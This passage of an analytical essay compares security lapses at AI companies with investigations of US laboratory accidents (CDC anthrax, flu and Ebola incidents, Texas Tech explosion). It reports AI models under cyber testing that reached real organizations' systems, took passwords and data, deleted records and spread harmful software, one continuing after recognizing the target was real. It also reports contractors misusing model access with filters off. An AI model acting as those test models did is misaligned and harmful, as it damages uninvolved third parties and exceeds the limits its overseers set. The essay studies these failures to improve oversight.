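This leak was easy to notice because the link was public, but Meta had no way to recall the copies people had downloaded. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get round its approval process, but said it still believed that its way of releasing the model balanced responsibility and openness. That July it released the model's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, so it evidently did not regard the leak as a disaster.

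A company that does want to keep its weights private takes on more risk with each researcher it approves. If each has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the file on, the chance of a leak is about 1% with ten recipients and 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, with a thousand. Checking applicants' credentials lowers the risk from each recipient but doesn't reduce the number of copies. Academics are used to sharing data with any colleague who has a good reason to ask, and the person who leaked LLaMA may well have seen the leak as that kind of sharing.

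### Misconfiguration

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys to DeepSeek's systems. The researchers said they found it within minutes. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz contacted the company, but did not say publicly how long it had been open or who else had accessed it. The logs began on 6 January and Wiz published its findings on 29 January, so the exposure may have lasted about three weeks.

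DeepSeek's chatbot had become a worldwide success that same month, and its engineers were probably busy keeping the service running.

Anthropic leaked internal information twice in March 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how AI companies protect the models they use internally, reports that a wrong setting in Anthropic's website content management system exposed information about Mythos Preview, an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The company attributed both leaks to human error.

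The essay seems a little harsh in treating these mistakes as evidence of low basic security at Anthropic. Neither involved model weights, and most companies guard draft web pages far less carefully than their main assets, so a leaked draft is weak evidence about how Anthropic stores a model. But "human error" doesn't explain much either. James Reason, who blamed the employer for the technician's broken stand, would have asked why one person's slip was enough to publish the material, and whether it was anyone's job to check.

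### Contractors

Anthropic's longest known lapse began in May 2025, when it started releasing models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons. For eleven months, none of these filters ran on conversations from human-feedback platforms, where hired workers talk to a model and judge its answers so that the developer can improve it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarizes the account Anthropic published in its August 2026 risk report.

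About 50,000 people had this access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside suppliers had vetted them, but many of these suppliers had no screening that could stop even the less capable kind of would-be weapon maker Anthropic plans for. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of its suppliers.

The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It switched off both the filters and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to a reviewer, so the filters' failure left no evidence. In terms of Reason's Swiss cheese model, the holes in two layers of defence lined up because the same flag had made both, and defences that share a switch effectively work as a single layer.

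Anthropic then had to search the raw transcripts. It used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to read everything the human users had written, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Of the remaining 440, all but 62 came from exercises in which people were trying to get dangerous answers. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the others chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

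This is fairly good news, but the check had weaknesses. Even if 30 of the 378 transcripts are clean, the rule of three implies that roughly one in ten of all 378 could be bad, which would be more than 30 transcripts. A contractor hired for dangerous-question exercises would also have had very good cover for asking dangerous questions. The review also depends on Claude Sonnet 5 having marked the right transcripts. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but said that finding it made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

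Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, did not address the feedback platforms as a source of risk. People who write risk assessments tend to list the systems they consider important, and a platform where temporary workers rate chatbot answers is easy to leave out.

Contractors also gained unauthorized use of Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes press reports that an unauthorized group reached the model through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic announced a limited release to selected partners. According to the August risk report, as covered by The Next Web, a few contractors at data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and used the models for things outside their assigned work. The key worked for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of this from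 an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes.

These two accounts probably describe the same event. Both involve the same model, the same month and access through contractors, and the two-week window could easily have opened on the day of the announcement. But in the press account an unauthorized group had access, while in the risk report it was the contractors themselves, and neither account refers to the other. Anthropic said that nobody took model weights, reached customer data or entered its core networks. Even without the weights, some people could use one of its most capable models for those two weeks with the biological filters off.

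### Models under test at a supplier

AI companies hire outside firms to test how well their models can hack. The firms build simulated networks, hide a piece of information in them and tell the model to break in and find it. The developer removes some of the usual protections for these tests. In 2026, several models under test got into the systems of real organizations that were not part of the test.

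Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases, all in test environments from one supplier, Irregular. Anthropic's instructions had told the models that they had no internet access. The machines were connected without either firm's knowledge, because of what Anthropic called "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner".

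On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic started looking for incidents in its own test runs only after this disclosure. It began reviewing 141,006 runs on 23 July and by the next day had identified three incidents, involving six runs and three organizations. In the incident Anthropic considered most serious, a model obtained passwords and several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organizations on 27 July. The two affected organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

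The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) argued that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. These runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It also reported that, in the intrusion it had already called the most serious, the model had deleted some of the real company's records as well as downloading user data in bulk.

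The weakness was in how the two firms divided the work. Anthropic wrote the sentence telling the model it was offline, and Irregular built the environment that was supposed to be offline. Apparently nobody was responsible for checking that it was. Anthropic acknowledged that either firm could have tested the connection beforehand, watched the runs as they happened or read more of the records afterwards. Casar asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs, and complained that Anthropic had not answered.

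Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That attitude is sensible for a company that wants its staff and suppliers to report mistakes, but the statement leaves unclear how the two firms had divided the duties beforehand. Irregular replied in general terms, calling for "closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem" (Fortune, 2026).

In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had been too ready to explain away signs that the systems were real, and reckless in pursuing the exercise. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognized that its target was a real company and carried on. Even so, Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended.

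In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted to "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the way the test environment was set up. It also said that the security work it had begun in April had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The document maintains that Anthropic's internal security "was not a contributing factor". This is true only if internal security excludes choosing and checking suppliers, which it surely shouldn't at a company that gives outsiders its most capable models with reduced protections.

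Relying on one supplier also spread the problem. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that incidents at the three competing companies involved the same testing firm. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore describes Anthropic's four cases as a supply-chain problem. Meta's case was similar to Anthropic's, since a misconfigured test environment had given its model internet access, according to The Decoder. But Collin Hogue-Spears, of the software security company Black Duck, said in SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* (2026) that OpenAI's models had "picked a lock" while Anthropic's had found the door open.

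OpenAI's case is the best evidence so far that insiders saw a warning and did not act on it. In a technical report cited by Casar, OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had noticed unauthorized communication by the models in late May but that nobody had escalated it. This is roughly what Diane Vaughan's work on *Challenger* would predict. Casar says Anthropic left questions unanswered, including whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed odd network traffic before 23 July.

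### Counting the causes

The table gives each failure one main cause. It counts Anthropic's four testing incidents as one failure because they involved the same supplier and the same kind of misconfiguration. It leaves out the OpenAI and Meta testing incidents, where the supplier's role is less well documented.

| Date | What was exposed | How long | Who noticed | What the organization said or did | Main cause |
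|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to December 2023 | Google: over 2,000 pages on AI computing, taken by Linwei Ding | About 19 months from first upload to discovery | Google | Reported the theft and testified | Employee |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI: staff discussions of its technology | Unknown | Unclear | Told staff, but not the public or the FBI | Outside intrusion |
| March 2023 | Meta: LLaMA weights | Permanently | The public | Defended its release policy | Approved outsider |
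| January 2025 | DeepSeek: chats, keys and over a million log entries | Perhaps three weeks | Wiz | Closed the database | Misconfiguration |
| May 2025 to April 2026 | Anthropic: models without biological filters or logging, open to about 50,000 people | Eleven months | Anthropic | Reported no clearly concerning misuse | Misconfiguration |
| July 2025 | xAI: confidential files, allegedly taken by Xuechen Li | Unclear | xAI | Sued Li | Employee (alleged) |
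| From January 2026 | Anthropic: real organizations' systems, open to models under test | Up to about seven months before discovery | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Blamed a misunderstanding, later also the models | Gap between company and supplier |
| March 2026 | Anthropic: unpublished information about Mythos Preview | Unclear | Outsiders | Cited human error | Misconfiguration |
| March 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Code source code | Unclear | Outsiders | Cited human error | Misconfiguration |
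| April 2026 | Anthropic: use of Mythos Preview | About two weeks | An outside tipster | Cut off access within 90 minutes | Approved outsider |
| Mid-2026 | OpenAI: internal code repository | Unknown | Hacktron | Fixed its flaw and paid $6,500 | Outside intrusion |

Misconfiguration is the largest category, with four cases. Employees, approved outsiders and outside intruders account for two each, and the gap between Anthropic and its supplier accounts for one. Some cases could reasonably be classified differently. For example, the missing biological filters mattered mainly because suppliers had screened the contractors so poorly, and the testing incidents were also misconfigurations. The total also depends on how incidents are grouped. Anthropic's testing failure can be counted as one supplier relationship, four incidents or seven test runs.

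Two patterns hold under most ways of sorting the cases. In eight of the eleven, nobody had to break in, because somebody already had legitimate access or had left a safeguard off. Outsiders were the first to notice in six cases, and the company in four. Anthropic found one of those four, the testing failure, only because OpenAI had just disclosed its own. This evidence suggests that an AI company would gain a good deal from routine work such as removing old permissions and checking settings, though this would not stop a capable state.

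### What gets disclosed

Anthropic accounts for five of the eleven failures, but this does not make it the least secure of these companies. Outsiders know about the missing filters and the testing incidents largely because Anthropic searched for them and published what it found. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was grateful to the company for voluntarily disclosing alarming things. The Next Web noted in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

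OpenAI has been less forthcoming about some of its failures. A newspaper revealed the 2023 break-in more than a year later. Semafor's *OpenAI implicated in another hack* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hacked a German website in May 2026 and that the company had declined to disclose it. Anthropic has also been selective, completely redacting one incident in its August report, although the Claude model it had asked to review the draft judged that incident among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave.

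The number of failures the public knows about is roughly the true number multiplied by the share the company notices and the share of those that becomes public. For example, a careful company might have 12 failures, notice half of them and publish two-thirds of those, so the public hears of four. A careless rival might have 24, notice a quarter and publish one-sixth of those, so the public hears of one. The careful company looks four times worse despite having half as many failures. Any scheme that ranks companies by their known incidents, or punishes them for each one, gives them a reason to stop looking for failures.

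The bias also differs by cause. Misconfigurations are easy to discover because anyone with a web browser may stumble on an open database. Theft by employees becomes public when the employer sues or prosecutors bring charges, but employers who want to avoid embarrassment can settle quietly. The bias differs by asset, too. American breach notification laws mainly concern personal information, and OpenAI's executives used similar reasoning in 2023 when they kept quiet about stolen technical details because no customer data had been taken.

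The desire for publicity may also inflate the count. The Decoder mentions observers who regard the summer's disclosures as marketing, since admitting that a model hacked somebody also advertises the model's power. That motive could explain some of the eagerness to publish the testing incidents, but it is unlikely to explain the disclosure about contractors' chats and a misused flag, which makes no one look good.

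The largest gap in the table is theft by governments. None of the eleven cases has been proven to be one, and the judge rejected the espionage charges against Ding, which came closest. But a competent intelligence service would copy what it wanted without damaging anything or asking for a reward. A company that took 19 months to notice one of its own engineers uploading files to a personal account would probably not have noticed a professional.

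## Official investigations of laboratory accidents

Accidents in American biology and chemistry laboratories are more fully documented than security failures at AI companies, because investigators could interview the people involved, read notebooks and door logs, and sometimes repeat the experiment.

The two most detailed sets of investigations cover three serious lapses at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014 and a 2010 accident at Texas Tech University in which a graduate student lost three fingers. The CDC is a federal public health agency, but its research teams had much of the independence that university groups have. All four accidents concern safety rather than security, although badges, keys and unauthorized transfers come up in the investigations more often than one might expect.

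### Anthrax at the CDC, June 2014

The CDC's bioterrorism response laboratory supports about 150 other laboratories that test suspicious samples. In June 2014 its staff were trying out a quick way to identify bacteria, using a mass spectrometer to analyze their proteins. The spectrometers were in BSL-2 laboratories, so the staff first had to kill the bacteria in their own BSL-3 laboratory. CDC (2014) reconstructed what happened next from interviews, procedures and training records.

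The laboratory's supervisor borrowed a method from another CDC team, which had used it on *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes fever in people and livestock. That team soaked the bacteria in chemicals including formic acid, spread a little of the liquid on a plate of growth medium after ten minutes, and waited 48 hours to see whether anything grew. The method worked for *Brucella*, but anthrax bacteria are harder to kill because they form spores, dormant cells with tough coats.

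On 5 June a fairly new member of the laboratory prepared liquid extracts from eight dangerous species, including anthrax, and spread samples on plates after ten minutes of chemical treatment. The scientist had understood from a telephone conversation with the other team that 24 hours was long enough to wait for growth. When nothing had grown by then, the scientist moved the remaining extracts, which had spent the 24 hours in the chemicals, to a BSL-2 laboratory, and over the following week took portions to two more.

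The scientist also meant to sterilize the plates and throw them away, but had trouble opening the sterilizer door and put them back in the incubator. On 13 June, eight days after the plating, a colleague took them out and found anthrax growing on one. If the door had opened easily, nobody would have discovered the mistake.

MLO's *CDC lab determines possible anthrax exposures; staff provided antibiotics/monitoring* (2014) reported that about 75 staff were under observation or on antibiotics. In *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, CDC director Frieden told Congress in July that the agency had recommended antibiotics to 81 people and later concluded that only about half of them could have been exposed. Managers struggled to work out who had been in which room, partly because staff followed each other through secure doors without swiping their own badges. For the first week nobody was clearly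 in charge. Some scientists learned of the danger only when they saw colleagues closing and disinfecting nearby laboratories.

Nobody fell ill. In later tests, the 24-hour treatment killed all the ordinary anthrax cells, and only four of 50,000 spores grew into colonies. The extracts that left the BSL-3 laboratory were therefore probably much less dangerous than the sample on the plate, which had been in the chemicals for only ten minutes.

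The CDC named one overriding cause, the lack of a written plan that senior scientists had reviewed and approved. A reviewer might have asked why the experiment needed a deadly strain. The supervisor worried that a harmless strain would give a different reading, but the manufacturer stated that the machine could not tell strains of the same species apart. A reviewer might also have found a 2012 paper concluding that the formic acid method did not sterilize anthrax.

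The same laboratory had made a similar mistake in 2006, when it sent live anthrax that it believed dead to a national laboratory and a private one. It then introduced new checks, including a signature from the principal investigator, for DNA taken from dangerous bacteria. In 2014 the staff were extracting protein and did not apply them. The scientist knew that colleagues filtered anthrax DNA before it left the BSL-3 laboratory, but assumed that protein extracts didn't need filtering because the borrowed method left that step out. The laboratory had fixed the 2006 accident too narrowly, and Frieden admitted that the whole agency had corrected individual incidents without dealing effectively with the broader pattern.

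Inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) then carried out a second investigation and found problems that the CDC had not reported. *U.S. inspectors find further anthrax violations, mishandling* (Begley and Morgan, 2014) describes expired disinfectant and keys left in refrigerators that held anthrax. *Second probe details more CDC anthrax lab problems* (Stobbe, 2014) adds that staff had moved dangerous germs in Ziploc bags and that some workers waited five days for a medical examination. The keys would have made it easier for someone in the building to steal anthrax. The CDC's own investigators were candid about many other problems, so they may have missed the keys because they were used to seeing them.

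### A flu virus and a 47-day silence

News of an accident in the CDC's influenza laboratories earlier that year took much longer to reach senior managers. CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) traces the accident to 17 January, when a scientist was growing two kinds of bird flu. One, H9N2, is usually mild in poultry, while the other, a strain of H5N1, kills poultry and can kill people.

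Handling the two viruses, H5N1 and H9N2, one after the other and disinfecting the workspace in between takes at least 90 minutes. According to entry records, the scientist signed out only 51 minutes after last visiting the freezer that held the viruses, and that time included a shower and a change of clothes. The scientist admitted rushing to get to a noon meeting. The division was also under pressure to produce data for a World Health Organization meeting on vaccines in February. Some H5N1 got into the H9N2, but investigators could not establish exactly what went wrong because the scientist had kept no notes of the procedure.

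In March the CDC sent some of the contaminated virus to a USDA poultry laboratory, where it killed chickens that should have survived. The laboratory told the CDC team's leader on 23 May, and the team confirmed the contamination that day, but the leader told no superior. A second CDC team still had the contaminated virus a month later, and the leader informed the branch chief only after that team asked about strange test results. Senior CDC leaders learned of the contamination on 9 July, 47 days after the team leader did.

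The investigators did not think the delay was deliberate. The team leader first worried that the CDC's error had caused a colleague at the poultry laboratory to waste resources, and later reasoned that there was nothing to report because everyone had handled the virus under strict containment. Official guidance was also unclear on whether an unauthorized transfer counted as a reportable release. A researcher at an AI company who finds model weights on the wrong server could easily see it the same way, as a mess to clean up with a colleague.

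The branch had more than 500 documents in its quality system, so a shortage of paperwork does not explain the accident. Two of the documents covered the same task but conflicted on whether to include a control sample. The laboratory needed an approved written procedure for handling several flu viruses on one day, but it had none.

### Ebola, five months into the reforms

On 11 July 2014 the CDC stopped all biological material from leaving its BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, then let each laboratory resume transfers after reviewing it. This was a stand-down, a halt to normal work while an organization checks and repairs its precautions. By October the CDC had reviewed 52 laboratories.

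The next accident happened on 22 December. CDC's *Report on the Potential Exposure to Ebola Virus* (2015) describes a study in which technicians took two mouth swabs a day from each guinea pig. One swab went into a liquid that kills the virus, and the other into a liquid that preserves it. Both liquids were clear, and the tubes were the same make and size. Blue caps marked the tubes with live virus, but the technicians removed the caps to put the swabs in, which left only a printed label to tell the tubes apart. One technician put the wrong set in the freezer. Another prepared the other set for transfer and then worked with it in a BSL-2 laboratory.

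A scientist noticed the missing labels in the freezer the next day and immediately raised the alarm. The technician stayed healthy, and swabs from the working days before and after contained no detectable live virus.

Reporting had clearly improved since the summer, although a possible exposure to Ebola is much harder to overlook than a contaminated flu sample. Prevention had improved less. In July the CDC had named the lack of an approved written plan as the overriding cause of the anthrax accident, but in December it still did not require one for a whole study, and the Ebola study had none. Senior staff had approved the steps for killing the virus, and the technicians followed them but used the wrong tubes. The branch was not yet properly using a new transfer form that both sides had to sign. Its chief had spent six months working on the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and a series of stand-ins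 had filled the post.

### The outside panel and the follow-up

The CDC also asked an 11-member panel of outside experts to examine its laboratories. CIDRAP's *Review panel finds CDC weak on lab safety* reports that the panel visited laboratories, surveyed staff about safety culture, and met employees and leaders, mostly in August and September 2014. Most of the panel's evidence therefore predates the Ebola accident.

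CDC's *Recommendations of the Advisory Committee to the Director Concerning Laboratory Safety* (13 January 2015) reports that many staff considered safety "something separate from and outside the primary missions" of public health and research. Some teams had set up their own safety programmes, but these varied across the agency. This fits Zohar and Luria's finding that work groups in one organization differ, although the panel did not compare the groups systematically.

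Many employees did not understand how the CDC responded to accidents or how it informed staff about them. Negative answers were most common among people who worked in BSL-3 and BSL-4 labs, especially those with a master's degree. The panel found this disturbing because these people handle the most dangerous organisms. They had also just been through the summer's shutdowns, which may have made their answers more negative than usual.

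The panel found that a "significant percentage" of staff feared that reporting an accident would harm them or the agency, though it gave no figure. It recommended that staff face personal consequences only for failing to report. This is more lenient than James Reason's just culture, which would still punish recklessness. But Frieden had already promised Congress "appropriate personnel action" against people who had contributed to the incidents or could have prevented them. CDC staff who had heard both messages had good reason to be careful about what they reported.

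The panel also found that many scientists regarded the CDC's safety office as mainly concerned with compliance and short of laboratory expertise. Scientists in some divisions had little or no contact with the office. The panel wanted someone in the director's office to be accountable for laboratory safety.

CDC's *OADLSS Report of Progress towards Addressing the Recommendations of The Advisory Committee* (2015) lists what the agency had done by 29 October 2015. A month earlier, it had appointed a head of laboratory science and safety in the director's office. A new board had to approve methods for killing dangerous organisms before material left the BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. Employees could report problems anonymously, and 161 staff had taken a risk assessment course. The CDC was still preparing guidance on near misses and piloting outside accreditation in five laboratories.

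The panel was less satisfied in its own follow-up of the same date. Government Executive's *CDC Makes Modest Progress in Improving Lab Safety* quotes it as calling the response to a second staff survey "disappointingly low". Some people, especially contractors, still feared retribution if they reported accidents or concerns. Some staff thought much of the agency's reaction was extra paperwork, and that signing a form did not necessarily make anyone safer. The panel also repeated, word for word, its January finding that people assessed the risks of proposed research inconsistently or not at all, so it may have been restating the old problem rather than reporting a new check.

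The CDC's *Written Testimony* (April 2016) to Congress reported that an internal group had made 148 recommendations. Work had begun on 138, and 44 were complete, or about 30%. The CDC had created new offices, rules and courses within about 16 months of the anthrax accident, but some staff, especially contractors, were still afraid to report. Anonymous reporting had not removed that fear, which is weak evidence against the idea that separating reports from discipline is enough. Staff may also need more than a year to see what happens to colleagues who speak up.

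### Texas Tech, 2010

The chemistry department at Texas Tech University had a contract to make and study new explosives so that others could learn to detect them. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the work through Northeastern University. The federal Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents but cannot fine anyone, published its account in *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*.

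The two principal investigators had set a limit of 100 milligrams on how much explosive anyone could make at once. They told some students in conversation and assumed that these students would tell newcomers. None of the students the board interviewed knew of a strict limit. They understood that they should make "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams, two to three times the limit.

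A fifth-year student and a first-year student had been making a nickel compound in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. They needed more for their tests and worried that separate batches might differ, so they decided to make about 10 grams at once, roughly 100 times the limit. Nobody weighed the product, so the true amount is unknown. The students did not ask a PI first, and no rule required them to. They had found that small amounts would not explode on impact when wet, and assumed that larger amounts would behave the same way.

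On 7 January 2010 the older student put about half of the batch in a mortar, wetted it with a solvent and gently broke up the lumps. He took off his goggles and walked away, then came back without them to stir it once more, and the compound detonated. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye.

About three years earlier, the same research groups had two near misses. In the first, a student fled when her reaction began to make loud bangs, and the groups concluded that she should have stayed to brief emergency responders. In the second, a student mixed up units and made 30 grams of a known explosive. The PI found out at a group meeting and immediately divided the explosive into smaller portions, but nobody outside the groups heard about the incident.

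The board believed that written procedures based on the second incident might have made the 2010 explosion less likely. This is plausible, but the injured student was present when the PI discovered the 30 grams and saw that the PI considered such a quantity dangerous, yet he still made 10 grams. Telling people about near misses may therefore achieve little unless someone also turns the lesson into a rule, such as requiring a PI's approval for any larger batch.

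The university's safety staff could not have enforced such a rule. Inspectors who checked the department's 118 laboratories often found violations. They reported these to the PI and the head of department, but in many cases nobody fixed them. The safety office had no power to close a laboratory. It belonged to the facilities department and reported to the vice president for administration and finance, who had no authority over professors. Some PIs thought the inspectors were "building a case" against them. The board found that PIs saw inspection as an intrusion on their academic freedom, and it compared the department to a collection of fiefdoms.

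Casadonte, who was head of department at the time, recalls in *Changing A Culture* (2016) that resistance from faculty, staff and students had made chemical safety inspections sporadic after 2003. The department's safety committee, made up mostly of professors without tenure, never met. It existed so that its members could count it towards their service duties.

Homeland Security's agreement had included conditions for research on people and animals, but none specifically for explosives. After the accident, all the universities in the programme stopped working with explosives until outside experts could audit their procedures. The halt lasted about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten elsewhere. Homeland Security then required a research safety plan from every university centre it funded. Texas Tech moved its safety office under the vice president for research, who controlled internal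 research money. An expert board recommended a limit of 500 milligrams for the whole programme, but the principal investigators at Texas Tech chose 50 milligrams for their own laboratories. This time, a university committee put the limit in writing.

The US Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Chemistry Lab Explosion* (2011) makes four recommendations. Two were for the university, which the board asked to extend its safety plan to hazards such as explosions and check that people followed it, and to set up a system for reporting incidents and near misses. The board asked the American Chemical Society to write guidance on assessing hazards in research laboratories. It also asked the federal workplace safety regulator to explain that its laboratory standard, the model for Texas Tech's plan, mainly concerned harmful exposure to chemicals.

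The board closed the recommendation about the safety plan as acceptable on 1 June 2015, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2015). It closed the one about near misses the same day, noting that the university had set up an online reporting system in 2014. In August it closed the American Chemical Society's recommendation, judging that the society had done more than the board asked. These decisions confirm that the plan, the reporting system and the guidance existed, but not whether students were reporting near misses or whether injuries had become less frequent.

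Casadonte gives some evidence of changed behaviour. By 2012 every laboratory researcher in the department had completed safety training. Safety staff could now change the locks on a laboratory that seriously broke the rules. Casadonte says this happened "2.5 times" but does not explain the half. He concluded that "a stick is more effective than a carrot to start".

His slides also describe a new accident, in which a small vial exploded in a research laboratory and cut a student's hand. The student was wearing goggles, a coat and gloves and working inside a protective hood. The head of department, the PI and safety staff were meeting about it within 15 minutes. This is encouraging, but the student was not making explosives, so the lighter injuries do not prove that the reforms worked.

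### Dugway, Texas A&M and UCLA

In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample that should have held only dead spores. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, which had mistakenly sent live spores to dozens of laboratories in the United States and abroad over about a decade. Dugway irradiated its spores to kill them, then tested part of each batch for survivors.

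CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* reports that a review committee recommended determining how much radiation kills anthrax spores and counting the spores as accurately as possible before irradiation. Testing part of a batch gives less assurance than it seems to. If ten live spores remain in a vial and a technician tests 5% of the liquid, the chance of missing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In its 2014 anthrax report, the CDC had promised that its regulators would press laboratories across the country to use proven killing methods. Dugway's error came to light ten months later, although most of the shipments predated the promise.

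In February 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University caught *Brucella* while cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to airborne bacteria. She was not authorized to work with *Brucella* but was there because she knew how to operate the chamber. The university knew of the infection by April 2006 and was legally required to report it to the CDC immediately. It reported the infection a year later, after the Sunshine Project, a small group that monitored research on biological weapons, demanded the university's records. The CDC suspended the university's work with select agents, the pathogens under special federal security rules, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

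The third case led to a criminal prosecution. On 29 December 2008 Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was using a syringe to transfer a liquid that catches fire in air. The syringe came apart and her clothes caught fire. She was not wearing a laboratory coat, and she died 18 days later. About two months before the fire, university inspectors had noted people in the same laboratory working without coats.

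In 2011 prosecutors charged the university's governing board and the PI, Patrick Harran, with felonies. This was apparently the first time American prosecutors had charged a professor over a laboratory accident. The board settled in 2012. In 2014 Harran accepted an agreement without pleading guilty. Its terms included 800 hours of community service and a $10,000 payment to a burn centre.

PIs learned from the prosecution that they could be personally liable for their staff's safety, which they had evidently not learned from an inspector's letter. The prosecution may have made some of them stricter and led others to say as little as possible after an accident. No investigation has measured which effect was larger.

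### What the accidents have in common

| Accident | Earlier warning | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| CDC, anthrax | The same laboratory sent out live anthrax in 2006 | A sterilizer door was hard to open |
| CDC, H5N1 | Other CDC laboratories had sent out live or wrong bacteria | Chickens died at another laboratory |
| CDC, Ebola | Two CDC reports in the previous six months | A colleague noticed missing labels |
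| Texas Tech | Two narrow escapes about three years before | The explosion |
| Dugway | The CDC's anthrax accident a year before | A recipient tested the sample |
| Texas A&M | None established | An outside group demanded records |
| UCLA | Inspectors noted missing coats | The fire |

In six of the seven cases, somebody had received a relevant warning, roughly as Reason and Diane Vaughan would predict. The Ebola accident best supports Charles Perrow's argument, since it resulted from a combination of small errors that had caused no trouble in two weeks of the same work. Even there, a reviewer could have pointed out that using two sets of nearly identical tubes was likely to lead to a mistake.

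Organizations discovered only one of these errors, the Ebola mix-up, through their own checks. Four others came to light through luck or an outsider, and two through an injury. Outsiders were also the first to notice six of the eleven failures at AI organizations, so poor detection is probably not limited to companies that are new to security.

Several accidents began when researchers changed part of a familiar procedure but kept the old precautions. At the CDC, they changed the bacterium from *Brucella* to anthrax and the product from DNA to protein. At Texas Tech, they changed the quantity. Factories can follow the same procedure for years, but researchers change their methods constantly, so a written procedure helps researchers mainly if it also specifies which changes need someone else's approval. AI companies have the same problem. The software flag that switched off Anthropic's biological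 filters was harmless until it applied to people outside the company.

Safety staff at both the CDC and Texas Tech also lacked influence over the scientists they were meant to advise. After the explosion, Texas Tech and its funder changed who could close a laboratory and who could withhold money, and the head of department thought this kind of pressure worked. His account supports the prediction that organizations improve when someone with real power insists that they do. But he was describing reforms in his own department, so his account needs independent confirmation.

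Senior officials often did not know how many accidents had happened in the laboratories they oversaw. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that senior officials at several federal departments did not routinely receive incident reports from their laboratories, usually because no rule required it. The Texas A&M and H5N1 cases show how easily a report can fail to reach higher levels even when people are required to make one.

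### How far to trust an investigation

Investigators can discover things that the people involved would not or could not tell them. The scientist who handled the flu viruses reported following the proper procedure, and only the entry records showed that there had not been enough time to do so. A questionnaire would have recorded the scientist's version. AI companies' logs are far more detailed than a laboratory's entry records, so investigators could in principle reconstruct their failures even better.

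Hindsight is a serious weakness of accident investigations. Once people know that an experiment went wrong, the shortcuts before it look reckless, although the same shortcuts may have done no harm many other times. The better investigators resist this. CDC doubted that waiting 48 hours instead of 24 would have revealed the live anthrax, because traces of the chemicals could have slowed its growth. CSB conceded that Texas Tech's general safety training would probably not have prevented the explosion.

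Hindsight also affects witnesses. The outside panel reported that scientists all along the chain in the H5N1 case had worried about breaking the select agent rules, and that none of them mentioned biosafety. It inferred that some laboratories put biosecurity first. But the team leader and the branch chief had told the CDC's own investigators that the select agent rules were not their first thought. The panel did most of its work in August and September, when everyone already knew those rules were at issue. The witnesses may have been remembering their worries from July rather than their first thoughts.

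An investigator's theory can also shape the findings. The Chemical Safety Board organized its inquiry around Reason's Swiss cheese model and concluded that every layer of safety management at Texas Tech had deficiencies. The same examination would probably find similar deficiencies at most universities. The findings are useful as a list of things to repair, but are not independent evidence that Reason's theory is right.

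The accidents that receive a full investigation are also unrepresentative. The CSB had gathered preliminary information on 120 incidents at university laboratories since 2001, and chose one explosion to study in depth. It noted that the United States had no national system for reporting such incidents. The CDC's accidents injured nobody, but they involved anthrax, bird flu and Ebola, and Congress held hearings. Less dramatic accidents with common causes get much less attention, and the sample excludes any that went unnoticed.

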